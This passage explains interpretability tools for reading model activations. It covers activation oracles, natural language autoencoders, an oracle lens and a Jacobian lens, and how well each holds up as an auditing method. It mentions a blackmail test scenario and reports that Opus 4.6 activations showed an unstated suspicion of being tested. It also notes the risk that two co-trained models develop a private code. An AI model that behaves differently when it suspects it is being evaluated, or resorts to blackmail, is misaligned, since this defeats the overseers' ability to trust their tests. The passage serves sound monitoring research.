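Other methods turn an activation into sentences instead of a list of words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Like a probe, it needs training examples with known answers.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is trained without answers. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

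An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could learn to use phrases in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning. For example, the verbalizer might write "the user is a doctor" whenever a text is formal, even if nothing in the text suggests that the user is a doctor, and the reconstructor might learn to rebuild formality from that phrase.

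Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with an "oracle lens". It also has one model that proposes phrases and another that converts them back into activations. But they trained the second model beforehand to match phrases with directions from the template lens, then kept it fixed while training the first, so it could not adapt to a private code. In the blackmail scenario, where the Jacobian lens listed "black", the oracle lens produced phrases about exposing the executive's affair. On average, its phrases accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activations, after rescaling to even out the variance across directions. The researchers acknowledge that NLAs reconstruct activations considerably better.

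Agreement between two methods can provide some evidence that their readings are real. An NLA-based system flagged 198 of about 94,000 activations from test conversations with Opus 4.6 as showing an unstated suspicion of being tested. A simple score based on the Jacobian lens ranked a flagged activation above an unflagged one 85 per cent of the time. The score rose when the researchers steered the model towards treating a conversation as a test, and fell on average when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. These checks suggest that both methods detect something about evaluation awareness, but not that any particular NLA sentence is true.

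In a comparison of auditing tools, an AI investigator used either NLA descriptions or Jacobian lens lists to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six conversations. The investigator did about as well with the lens as with the NLA descriptions in four conversations, and clearly worse in two. But the answer key came largely from the NLA research itself, so an NLA error could count as a correct answer.

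In one of the two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the NLA, the model had represented the user as Russian from the start of the prompt, before the word "vodka". The lens showed no Russian-related words that early, so the investigator rejected the claim and lost marks. The NLA may have detected something the lens missed, or it may have produced a false explanation that fitted the Russian reply. A direct test would replace the early activations with ones from a similar message by someone who was clearly not Russian. If the model then answered in English, the NLA's claim would be much more credible.
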